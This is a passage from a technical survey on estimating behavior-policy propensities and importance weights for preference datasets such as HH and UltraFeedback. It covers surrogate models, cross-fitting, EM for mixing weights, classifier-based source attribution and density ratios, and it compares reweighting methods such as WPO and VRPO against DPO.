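A surrogate trained for a few epochs will be somewhere between learning μ and memorizing the responses, and the available theory gives little assurance about that case. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023) studies a much simpler problem, in which a logistic regression with d inputs estimates each person's chance of getting a treatment. When the same n people are used to fit the regression and to estimate the treatment's effect, the estimated propensities work better than the true ones only if n is at least of the order of d². Below that, bias dominates. Correcting for the bias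 lowers the requirement to about d^1.5.

If we ignore the constants, UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses would satisfy the first condition for up to roughly 500 inputs and the second for up to roughly 4,000. The surrogate that Xu and colleagues used for HH has 1.5 billion parameters. Parameters in a pretrained network are not equivalent to inputs to a logistic regression, and fine-tuning may change the network in far fewer than 1.5 billion directions. Even so, this result does not support same-data estimation at such a scale. Su and colleagues also assume that the logistic model is correct and that no propensity is close to zero.

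Long responses add another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra error from estimating the policy, and it contains a factor C²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and C is at least as large as any single-step ratio between the target policy and a candidate behavior policy. Even if C were only 1.1, the factor for 200 tokens would be about 4 × 10¹⁶. A bound that large guarantees nothing, though the real error could be much smaller.

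Two experiments suggest that same-data estimates can be accurate at some point during training. LeBrun and colleagues found that a medium-sized GPT-2's average error on its own training sentences fell to nearly zero by about the fifth epoch, for both common and rare sentences. Its probabilities for new sentences were still too low. In the robot experiments, Hanna and colleagues found that weights were too large early in training and too small later, so the error reached a minimum in between, slightly before the validation loss did. They looked for a rule that would stop training at that minimum but didn't find one. Someone with a real preference dataset can't locate the minimum by measuring the error, because they don't have the true probabilities.

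The same-data result is much more likely to hold when the analyst has only a few numbers to estimate. If the analyst can rescore responses under the original open models and lacks only their temperatures and mixing weights, there are a few dozen unknowns and hundreds of thousands of responses, so splitting the data has little benefit. But a large surrogate fitted to whole responses needs separate data.

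### Cross-fitting

Setting aside half the dataset to train the surrogate would leave only the other half to reweight. Cross-fitting avoids that loss by letting each part of the data take both roles:

1. Divide the prompts at random into several groups, say five.
2. Train a surrogate on the responses in four of the groups, and use it to score the responses in the fifth.
3. Repeat with a new surrogate for each of the other groups.
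4. Compute the importance weights from these scores and train the reward model on the whole dataset.

Every response then has a propensity from a surrogate that was not trained on it. With five groups, the analyst trains five surrogates, each on 80% of the data. For the doubly robust methods, the analyst should cross-fit the preference model in the same way.

All the responses to one prompt should go in the same group, because one response can reveal a lot about the others. In HH, each whole conversation should go in one group. A later turn includes the earlier chosen responses in its history, so a surrogate trained on that turn may be trained on the text of a response it will have to score. Near-duplicate prompts should also go in the same group.

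Cross-fitting can't correct for responses that were in the base model's pretraining data. HH has been public since 2022 and UltraFeedback since 2023, so a newer base model may have been pretrained on either. A base model from before the dataset's release avoids the problem but is likely to be weaker.

The analyst must also choose the number of epochs without using the held-out group. One way is to reserve part of the four training groups for validation and stop training when the validation loss is lowest. This is a reasonable default, although Hanna and colleagues found that the surrogate with the lowest validation loss doesn't always give the most accurate weighted estimate. In one of their robot tasks, a smaller network with a worse validation loss gave an estimate with about 25% less error.

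Held-out scores tend to be too low, especially for rare text, as LeBrun and colleagues found. Calibrating the weights as a final step may help. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares "cross-calibrated" weights with uncalibrated ones fitted on the full training sample in two control benchmarks. Calibration cut the average error from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of recorded control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Those weights compare how often two policies reach a situation and act in a certain way, which is easier to estimate than the probability of a 305-token response.

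## Estimating the mixture or the weight itself with a classifier

A surrogate model has to learn the probability of every token in a response. An analyst who still has some of the original models can solve a much simpler problem by estimating the share of responses that each model wrote, or the chance that a particular model wrote a particular response. An analyst with none of the models can skip propensities and train a classifier to estimate the importance weight directly. This works only when the target policy's responses are similar enough to those in the dataset that a classifier can't easily tell them apart.

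### Mixing weights from unlabeled responses

Suppose the analyst can rescore every response under every component, but the copy of the data has no source labels. The mixture probability also requires the mixing weights, which expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate. It starts from a guess, such as equal weights, and repeats two steps:

1. For each response, compute the chance that each component wrote it: p(j|x,y) = α_j μ_j(y|x) / [ sum over k of α_k μ_k(y|x) ].
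2. Set each new α_j to the average of p(j|x,y) over all the responses.

Here is one round for five short responses and two models, starting from weights of 0.5:

| Response | Probability under A | Probability under B | Chance that A wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The last column averages 0.61, so A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61. A second round raises it to 0.68, and it settles at 0.77 after further rounds.

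In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) use EM to estimate how common each class is in unlabeled data, and warn that it can stop at a local maximum. When the component probabilities are fixed, any local maximum is also a global one, because the total log-probability of the data is a concave function of the weights. The starting weights must still be positive, since EM never changes a weight of zero.

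With long responses, EM does little more than count how many responses each model wrote, because the model that wrote a response usually accounts for nearly all of its mixture probability. Small errors in the weights also do little harm. If every weight is within a factor of two of the truth, the mixture probability is too, regardless of the response's length.

EM could also estimate how often the UltraFeedback team used each version of a principle in its system prompts. If a copy of the data names the model but omits the principle, the analyst can treat each version as a component and score each response with that version in the system prompt. The team chose principles differently for different sources of instructions, so the analyst should run EM separately for each source.

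### When the data determine the weights

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) shows that the data determine the mixing weights if the component distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no component equals a weighted sum of the others. For example, suppose model C's response distribution is the average of A's and B's. A dataset written by C alone then has the same distribution as one written in equal parts by A and B, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases.

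The weights are hard to estimate when the components are similar but not identical. In Lecestre's bound, the total error in the weights is at most about 2.8 times the error in the estimated mixture, divided by a measure of how far apart the components are. That measure runs from 0 to 1. When it is 0.1, the total error in the weights can be up to about 28 times the error in the mixture.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless for estimating propensities. The two explanations in the coin-flip example give every response the same mixture probability, and the denominator depends only on that probability. Much the same is true when an analyst can't tell how often the team used each of two similar principles, as long as both principles give the recorded responses similar probabilities. The ambiguity matters more if the analyst wants to apply the weights to other prompts, where the components may differ.

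Errors in the component probabilities are more serious. If two sibling models differ by 10 nats on a typical response, and a wrong temperature makes the analyst's scores for one of them 20 nats too low, EM will assign nearly all of that model's responses to its sibling.

Some responses may come from a source that is missing from the list. Lecestre proves that the error they add to the estimated shares depends on how many there are, not on what they look like. If humans wrote 2% of the responses in a dataset, the estimated shares of its models would therefore still be reasonable. But all the listed models might give the human responses far too little probability, which could make the importance weights for those responses enormous.

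### Estimating shares without full probabilities

Saerens and colleagues' own version of EM needs a classifier instead of component probabilities. The analyst trains the classifier on labeled examples with known class shares, then adjusts its outputs to new shares:

adjusted P(j|x,y) ∝ P(j|x,y) · (new share of j / share of j in the training data)

Averaging the adjusted probabilities gives the next estimate of the shares. In a test with two artificial classes, the team trained a small neural network on equal numbers of each and applied it to test sets with different shares. EM estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7% and a true share of 90% as 85.6%. An older method, which corrects the classifier's counts using its known error rates, gave 18.1% and 80.9%. Both methods erred toward the 50% share in the training data.

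Researchers can also estimate each source's share of a corpus when individual texts are hard to classify. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a 2024 study of peer reviews, treats a collection of reviews as a mix of human and AI writing and estimates the AI share from adjectives alone. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, estimate the shares of several models and of human authors at once. They choose the shares so that the sources' word frequencies, weighted by those shares, best match the frequencies in real scientific abstracts. A classifier that chose among four companies' recent models was only about 60% accurate on revised abstracts, compared with 25% for guessing.

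These methods would suit a preference dataset if the analyst can get labeled samples from each source. They estimate the α's but not the response probabilities, so the analyst would still need component scores to compute a denominator.

### Bayes' rule with one scorable model

Suppose the analyst can score responses under only one component, k, and has a classifier that estimates P(k|x,y), the chance that k wrote a response. Bayes' rule says that P(k|x,y) = α_k μ_k(y|x) / μ(y|x). Solving for the mixture probability gives

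μ(y|x) = α_k μ_k(y|x) / P(k|x,y)

The unknown models have dropped out of the formula, and the classifier makes up for them. Take a model with a mixing weight of 1/17 that gives a response a log-probability of −120, and suppose the classifier's P is 0.98. Then

log μ(y|x) = log(1/17) − 120 − log 0.98 = −2.83 − 120 + 0.02 ≈ −122.8

The classifier's contribution is tiny here. If it had given 0.90 instead, the answer would have changed by less than 0.1 nats.

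The formula holds for every component, including those that didn't write the response, but it is useless when P is close to zero. Suppose the only model the analyst can run gives the same response a log-probability of −160. The true P is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and no classifier can learn to output a number that small from a few thousand examples. Even with a very confident output of 10⁻⁶, the formula gives −149.0 instead of −122.8. The propensity is then 26 nats too low, and the importance weight is more than 200 billion times too large.

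This is because a relative error in P becomes the same relative error in the propensity. Mistaking 0.98 for 0.97 changes the propensity by 1%, while mistaking 0.001 for 0.01 changes it tenfold, even though both of those smaller values mean k almost certainly didn't write the response.

With 17 equally common models, P is close to zero for most long responses, since each model wrote only about 6% of them. The formula is more useful when the scorable models wrote most of the data. In UltraFeedback, the analyst could add up the weighted probabilities from the 14 open models and divide by the chance that any of them wrote the response. If the classifier estimates that chance as 0.8 for a short answer such as "Paris.", dividing by 0.8 accounts for the three closed models. For a long response by GPT-4, that chance is close to zero and the formula fails.

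The result can be biased unless the classifier sees the prompt as well as the response, because P depends on both, and reflects each model's real share of the dataset. Suppose the analyst trains it on equal numbers of responses from k and from all the other models together, and it gives P = 0.98. The odds are 49 to 1, but k's real share is 1/17, so the correct odds are 49/16, or about 3 to 1. Correcting them lowers P to about 0.75 and raises the estimated log-propensity by 0.26.

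The analyst also needs α_k from documentation or labels, because unlabeled data usually can't determine it when only one component is known. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (2016) points out that, in general, mixing proportions aren't identifiable without further assumptions. For example, suppose model A always answers "Paris." and 60% of the responses in the data are "Paris." Model A might have written all of those, or it might have written 20% of the data while the other sources answered "Paris." half the time. The data show only that model A's share is at most 60%.

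### How well classifiers recognize a model

Classifiers can identify the source of a response well when the candidates are different models. Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to every model and collected 11,000 responses from each, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They fine-tuned LLM2vec, a model that turns text into numerical features, to predict which model wrote each response. It was 97.1% accurate for five commercial chat models and 96.3% for four small open ones. For the small models, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99% when the test prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts. Shuffling the words of each response barely reduced accuracy, which means that much of the signal is in the choice of words.

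Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing, and UltraFeedback contains several such families. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models that differed only in their random seeds. Their classifier identified the source 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Anthropic's successive online models for HH were probably easier to tell apart than these three, since training changed them from week to week, but they shared a common origin.

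When the classifier confuses two siblings, the error in the propensity can depend on which one is scorable. Suppose siblings A and B are equally common, a response is 10 nats more probable under A than under B, and the classifier gives each a 50% chance. If A is the scorable model, the error is 0.7 nats. If B is the scorable model, the true P is about 0.00005 and the error is 9.3 nats.

Without any source labels, the analyst would have to train the classifier on new responses from whichever models are still available, and these may be later versions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested this with five model families, training on the oldest version of each. The table includes the classifier from Sun and colleagues and ATLAS, a new method that adapts a language model to each family's text and compares the resulting likelihoods:

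| Test responses | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, familiar kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions, familiar kinds of text | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Later versions, new kinds of text | 65.3% | 74.3% |

ATLAS resembles a set of surrogate models, one per source, but its scores aren't propensities. It doesn't condition on the prompt, and it limits each token's influence so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the score. *kNNProxy* (2026) also compares likelihoods under a surrogate for each source, including closed models, and averaged 84% accuracy across four models. Using a likelihood as a denominator is much more demanding than picking the right source, because the likelihood itself must be accurate, not just highest under the right surrogate.

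Models trained on one another's outputs are also harder to tell apart. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked five frontier models to name the source of a text without a list of candidates. The three strongest attributed almost all of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. The paper notes that such errors fit public reports that some developers train on rivals' outputs. Several of UltraFeedback's open models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, were also trained on outputs from OpenAI models.

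High accuracy doesn't guarantee good probabilities. A classifier that is right 97% of the time might give its answer a probability of 0.9999 every time. Before using the classifier's probabilities in Bayes' rule, the analyst should check their calibration on held-out responses with known sources.

### Inferring sampling settings

The sampling settings of a single model leave much weaker traces. Given a single response, Sun and colleagues' classifiers could barely tell which sampling method or temperature one Llama model had used (see the section on rescoring). Sampling settings were easier to detect in text from older models. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers could infer sampling choices from the text alone.

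An analyst who has the original model can instead pick the temperature that makes the recorded tokens most probable, as the section on rescoring suggested. Mikhaylovskiy (2026) tested the accuracy of this estimate in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, using ten 200-token texts generated at each of a range of temperatures from about 0 to 2.4. For most models, the estimates were close to the true temperature in the middle of the range but systematically wrong at both ends. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so the setting can't be recovered from the text.

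Using a different model for scoring sometimes works. Models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families gave reasonable temperature estimates for one another's text, but Gemma and Phi models did poorly, in some cases with almost no relation between the estimated and true temperatures. Mikhaylovskiy also used Qwen3-14B to score 300 HH texts and got an average temperature estimate of 1.006. The estimate describes how well Qwen's probabilities fit the text, so it doesn't show that Anthropic sampled at a temperature of 1. Even human-written Yelp reviews got an estimate of 1.03.

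*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also works with sets of responses. Its statistical test can detect when a service has departed from a known default temperature or top-p setting. An analyst could adapt this idea to check whether a dataset's responses are consistent with guessed settings.

The most precise methods send new prompts to the original system. In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) repeatedly ask for an item such as a random month and count the distinct answers. If some answers that should be likely under the model never appear, truncation has probably removed them. For top-k sampling on four open models, their estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) recovers temperatures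 in a similar way, with an estimate of 0.857 for a true value of 0.85.

The analyst can't collect responses to new prompts from a finished dataset, but part of this reasoning still applies if the original model is available. The analyst can use the model to rank each recorded token by probability among all the possible tokens at that position. If none of a model's 4.6 million tokens in UltraFeedback ranks below 50th, the team very likely used top-k sampling with k = 50. A single token ranked 300th would rule that out, though rounding can change ranks slightly.

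### Estimating the weight by classification

When no component can be scored, the analyst can still estimate the importance weight without any densities:

1. Have the target policy answer the dataset's prompts. No one needs to judge these responses.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the new responses from the dataset's, given the prompt and the response.
3. Convert its output D, the estimated chance that a response came from the target policy, into a weight.

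With n_π new responses and n_μ dataset responses to the same mix of prompts, an ideal classifier gives

D / (1 − D) = (n_π/n_μ) · π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

and therefore

w(x,y) = (n_μ/n_π) · D / (1 − D)

In the two-response example from the first section, response B has probability 0.6 under the target policy and 0.2 under the behavior policy. With equal numbers of responses from each policy, D for response B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and its odds of 3 to 1 match the correct weight of 3. Response A gets odds of 1 to 2, which match its weight of 0.5. The analyst should cross-fit the classifier, as with a surrogate.

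This approach handles closed models and human writers without special treatment. It can also estimate pair weights if the classifier compares pairs of new responses with the dataset's pairs, with the responses in each pair randomly ordered. The classifier can then learn how the team matched models and selected pairs. But if selection depended on noisy scores, as in binarized UltraFeedback, the preference labels on the selected pairs are also a biased sample, and weights based only on the two texts can't correct that.

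The prompts have to match across the two datasets the classifier compares. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, that a classifier's odds describe the history and the next step together. If new conversations have different histories from those in HH, the odds reflect both that difference and the difference between the policies. Having the target policy answer the recorded histories avoids this.

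### When the classifier is almost always right

The results from Sun and colleagues count against this method. If a classifier can tell two models apart 97–99% of the time, it can probably tell the target policy's responses from the dataset's about as well. When classification is this accurate, the estimated weights are very poor, for three reasons.

One problem is a lack of overlap. Correct importance weights average 1 over responses sampled from the behavior policy. If almost every response in the dataset should have a weight near zero, rare responses with huge weights must make up the rest of the average, and the dataset may contain none of them. The classifier then has to estimate their weights from few or no examples. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues call this a "density chasm", in which the responses needed to estimate the ratio are extremely rare under both policies.

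If a classifier separates its training examples perfectly, those examples also no longer determine the size of the weights. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing until training stops. Suppose two dataset responses have log-odds of −6 and −8, which makes the first weight about 7 times the second. If further training doubles the scores to −12 and −16, the ratio becomes about 55, although the classifier labels both responses as before. The weights then depend mostly on how long training runs and on any penalty for large scores.

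The classifier may also rely on incidental formatting. If the team trimmed trailing spaces or cut responses off at a length limit, and the analyst didn't do the same to the new responses, the classifier can identify the source from these details alone. Processing both sets the same way removes these formatting differences but leaves the real differences in wording.

Even perfect weights would be unstable for long responses. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues show that when the ratios at each step are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight is the average squared ratio for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. If the one-step average is 1.05, a mild mismatch, then the average squared weight for a 305-token response is about 3 million, more than ten times the quarter of a million responses in UltraFeedback.

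Their survey also covers telescoping, which replaces one difficult comparison with a chain of easier ones. The analyst finds intermediate distributions, estimates the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiplies the results. Saved checkpoints might serve as the intermediate distributions if the target policy started out as a model much like those in the dataset. But the errors also multiply, so if ten ratios are each 20% too high, their product is about six times the true value.

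### Relative ratios

A relative ratio avoids enormous weights by adding some of the target policy to the denominator:

r(x,y) = π(y|x) / [ γ π(y|x) + (1 − γ) μ(y|x) ]

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. The denominator is never smaller than γπ, so the ratio can't exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.1, an ordinary weight of 3 becomes 2.5, a weight of 100 becomes 9.2, and a weight of a million becomes just under 10. To estimate the ratio with a classifier, the analyst compares responses from the target policy with a blend of 10% target responses and 90% dataset responses.

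The bound changes what is being estimated. A relative ratio is the correct weight for responses from the blend, but the judged responses come only from μ, so weighting them this way gives an average for a policy somewhere between μ and π. In the two-response example with γ = 0.5, the relative weights are 0.67 for A and 1.5 for B. After rescaling, the weighted data represent a policy that answers A 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the behavior policy and 40% for the target policy. The estimated average loss is 0.38, between the behavior policy's 0.30 and the target policy's 0.50, and more data won't bring it any closer to 0.50.

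This may be reasonable, because a stable estimate for a nearby policy can be more useful than an unstable one for the right policy. The analyst should then report γ and describe the result as a partial correction.

### Ratios of preferred to rejected responses

Some alignment methods estimate a density ratio unrelated to propensities. Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO; Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) estimates how common a response is among rejected responses relative to preferred ones. It uses this ratio to train a language model to imitate the preferred responses, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. One version of its loss is the same as a classifier's, so its code can look much like the code for a classifier that estimates importance weights.

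The two ratios answer different questions. For pairs drawn independently from μ, the section on surrogates gave the densities of preferred and rejected responses in terms of the propensity and the average win rate, W(y). Dividing the rejected density by the preferred one gives

(1 − W(y)) / W(y)

and the propensity cancels. A response with a win rate of 0.75 has a ratio of 1/3 whether its propensity is 0.36 or 10⁻³¹.

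DDRO can be unstable when preferred and rejected responses barely overlap. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) fixes this with a relative ratio, which divides the density of preferred responses by the density of a blend of preferred and rejected ones. This keeps the ratio bounded, but it still reflects preference judgments rather than how likely each response was to be generated.

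Both methods assume that the blend of preferred and rejected responses matches the reference policy, which is natural if the reference model wrote the data. With UltraFeedback, the blend is close to μ and may be far from the developer's starting checkpoint.

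## Using the reference model's score as a substitute

An analyst can treat a response's score under the reference policy, π_ref, as its propensity. Unlike surrogates and classifiers, this method needs no extra training, because DPO already computes that score for both responses in every pair.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, do this in a variant of DPO. They multiply each pair's loss by

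w = π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x) / ( π_ref(y_w|x) π_ref(y_l|x) )

where π_θ is the model in training. They also clip the weights to control their variance. Their abstract describes a maximum weight, but their formula takes the larger of the weight and a constant, which would set a minimum. Anyone implementing the method should follow the abstract, since a minimum does nothing about very large weights.

### When the reference score is exact

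The reference score equals the true propensity if the reference model wrote the responses at temperature 1 without truncation. If the two responses were also drawn independently and nobody selected pairs afterwards, the pair weight is correct. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the data. They prove that the weighted loss, without clipping, then has the same average as the DPO loss on fresh pairs from π_θ, provided π_θ and the reference model have the same support. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues meet these conditions because their own fine-tuned model generated all 278,496 pairs at temperature 1.

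When other models or people wrote the data, the correct weight for a response has two factors:

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] · [ π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x) ]

The substitute keeps the factor π/π_ref, which reflects how training has changed the policy, and sets π_ref/μ to 1. It therefore ignores any difference between the reference model and the models that wrote the responses. When training starts, π equals π_ref, so every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary DPO, even if the reference model wrote none of the responses.

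As with rescoring under the wrong numerics, the reference score is too low on average, which makes the weights too large. The error is likely to be greater for text from stronger models or people, which contains facts, formats and phrasing that the reference model rarely produces. The error also differs from response to response, so rescaling all the weights by the same factor can't remove it.

### Unfamiliar style and extra length

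Suppose three responses to a prompt are equally common in the data, each with a log-propensity of −100. Response A is 100 tokens long and written much as the reference model would write it. B is also 100 tokens long but in an unfamiliar style. C is in the familiar style but 300 tokens long. The reference model's log-probabilities are too low by 0.1 nats per token for the familiar style and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one.

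If the target policy also gives each response a log-probability of −100, all three should have the same weight. The table shows their weights relative to A's when the reference score is the denominator:

| Response | Tokens | Reference log-probability | Relative weight | Relative weight after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar style | 100 | −110 | 1 | 1 |
| B: unfamiliar style | 100 | −150 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
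| C: familiar style, longer | 300 | −130 | 5 × 10⁸ | 1 |

The weights look much more reasonable when the target policy is the model in training, because it started out as the reference model and also assigns low probability to the same text. Suppose training has raised the three log-probabilities to −109, −148 and −129. The substitute weights are then 2.7, 7.4 and 2.7, but the correct weights are e⁻⁹, e⁻⁴⁸ and e⁻²⁹. B's weight relative to A's is still 2 × 10¹⁷ times too large.

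### Dividing by length

The last column of the table uses a common remedy, dividing each response's log-probabilities by its number of tokens, |y|, before computing the weight. This is the same as raising the weight to the power 1/|y|. It removes C's error and reduces B's to a factor of 1.5.

Length normalization shrinks correct weights just as much as incorrect ones. A response that should have a weight of 1,000 gets 1.07 if it has 100 tokens and 1.02 if it has 300. The weighted data are then almost the same as the unweighted data and no longer represent the target policy. Length normalization is a reasonable way to stabilize training, but it removes most of the correction.

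Ackermann and colleagues flattened their weights even though they had exact propensities. In all their language-model experiments, they blended some of the target policy into the denominator, then raised each pair's weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They suggest the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios, which length normalization gives, as a good guideline.

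Such flat weights make it hard to tell how much the reweighting contributed to their results. In a single-seed summarization test, ordinary RLHF had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the anchor of the Kullback–Leibler penalty to a more recent policy, without any reweighting, raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also refits the reward model with weights, reached 68.6% after one refit and 71.7% after two.

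### Weighted Preference Optimization

The weights in Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) don't include a propensity. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, justify the method with a thought experiment. If we sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and kept only those in the preference dataset, then after enough draws each recorded pair would turn up in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x). Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product has the same effect without the sampling.

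The product is tiny for long responses and varies enormously between pairs, so Zhou and colleagues normalize by length. The weight for one response is

w(x,y) = exp( (1/|y|) · sum over t of log π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) )

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A pair's weight is the product of its two response weights. The weights change as the policy changes, but the training step treats them as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating them.

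This weight has a flaw that Zhou and colleagues correct with an "alignment" step. They want responses from the current policy to have a weight of about 1, but a model that is unsure how to continue gives low probabilities even to its own text. They tried two adjustments to each token's probability:

- Greedy alignment divides it by the probability of the most likely token at that position.
- Sampled alignment divides it by the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy.

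If three tokens at a position have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy alignment divides each by the largest, 0.7. Sampled alignment divides each by the sum of their squares, 0.54, which gives 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. If every position looked like this, the policy's own text would have a typical weight of 0.45 without alignment, 0.64 with greedy alignment and 0.83 with sampled alignment. Both divisors depend only on the current policy, so neither can substitute for a propensity.

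Zhou and colleagues trained two models on binarized UltraFeedback and compared them with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions. The win rates are averages over five runs, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. With Mistral-7B, DPO scored 20.6% and WPO scored 24.4%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 28.2% and WPO scored 33.8%. When the training data also included the model's own responses, WPO outscored DPO by 4.1 points with Mistral and 1.6 points with Llama.

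The alignment step accounts for a good part of the improvement. For Mistral, WPO scored 22.0% without alignment, 23.0% with greedy alignment and 24.4% with sampled alignment, the default. The weights also improved results with other training losses, by 4.4 points for IPO, 0.4 for SimPO and 6.2 for KTO, a method that learns from unpaired responses. The paper's best result, 76.7%, came from a stronger base model and a reward model that chose the pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

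One result suggests that WPO may help for reasons other than correcting the distribution. Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as using both responses, while weighting by the preferred response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. A correct pair weight depends on both responses, so dropping either one should hurt if the gains came from a better match to the target policy. Perhaps WPO helps because it puts less weight on suppressing responses that the model would hardly ever write.

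### What happens without a denominator

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO corrects the shift only when the behavior policy is uniform. The two-response example from the first section illustrates this. The behavior policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Weighting by the target probabilities makes A's share of the data proportional to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and B's to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. So A makes up 73% of the weighted data instead of 40%, and the estimated loss is 0.34 instead of 0.50. With a uniform behavior policy, the shares would be the correct 40% and 60%.

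This problem is hard to see in the thought experiment because the dataset there is treated as a list of distinct pairs. The WPO loss sums over every entry, so an answer recorded eight times counts eight times. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, but a model that often produces a certain kind of answer will add many variations of it to the dataset, and WPO doesn't correct for how many there are.

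Ackermann and colleagues accept that uniformity may be a reasonable assumption when the generator is unknown. They also write that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but their results are more mixed than that. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own reference answers, as judged by a large reward model:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
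| Summarization, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

WPO scored higher in three of the six settings, all of them summarization. Only the first row averages several runs, so differences of about a point mean little. The comparison may also understate WPO's performance, because Ackermann and colleagues used the length-normalized weight without alignment, the only version they found in the public code.

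### Is the shortcut worth taking?

The main argument for using the reference model's score is convenience. It requires no extra model and almost no computation, and it works for responses from closed models and human writers because it doesn't depend on who wrote them. The weights start at 1 and change gradually, so training is unlikely to become unstable early on. If the reference model did write the data, or if a developer has collected new responses from it, this is the right method.

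The argument against using the reference model's score for a public dataset is that it describes the reference model rather than the model that wrote the response. Two developers who start from different checkpoints would assign different propensities to the same UltraFeedback response, even though its origin is the same. Weights based on this score are stable mainly because they leave out the largest part of the correction. They may still improve benchmark results, as WPO's weights sometimes do, which is a fair reason to use them but not evidence that the reweighted data represent the target policy.

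### VRPO's claim about the HH reference policy

Some researchers argue that the reference policy is close enough to the behavior policy even for a public dataset. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, make this argument for HH. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), trains an auxiliary model to predict people's preferences and then computes

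ordinary loss − predicted loss on the recorded pairs + predicted loss on fresh pairs from π_ref

If the recorded pairs came from π_ref, the two predicted losses cancel on average, which leaves the ordinary loss with less noise. Otherwise, the difference between the two predictions can bias the result.

Ye and colleagues call a reference policy "well-specified" if it is very close to the true one. They write that external datasets can meet this condition when well-trained reference policies are available, giving HH as an example. Their HH reference policy is a surrogate that generated none of the HH data. They made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on the chosen and rejected responses, as Xu and colleagues did for DRPO.

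The recipe has some merit, for the reasons given in the section on surrogates. But this small model has to imitate all three stages of HH, whose main models were about 35 times its size. Bai and colleagues also report that some of the RLHF models were trained on different blends of helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a very small share of the responses came from smaller models.

Even a surrogate that perfectly matched the distribution of single responses in HH would not reproduce its pairs. VRPO draws its two fresh responses independently, so it can pair a response typical of the base model with one typical of a late RLHF model. In HH, both responses in a pair usually came from the same stage. HH also leaves out the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which VRPO's fresh pairs include. The two predicted losses therefore will not necessarily cancel.

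Ye and colleagues' evidence for their claim is indirect. VRPO beat DPO in 78–81% of comparisons on HH, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but by less on the TL;DR summaries. They describe the TL;DR reference policy as misspecified because it was trained on a filtered version of the data. The two experiments also differ in their tasks and base models, so the reference policy may not explain the gap. They also report that the HH reference policy's responses lose more often than they win against the dataset's chosen responses. This would happen if the reference policy matched the behavior policy, since each chosen response has already won a comparison, but it would also happen if the reference policy were simply worse.

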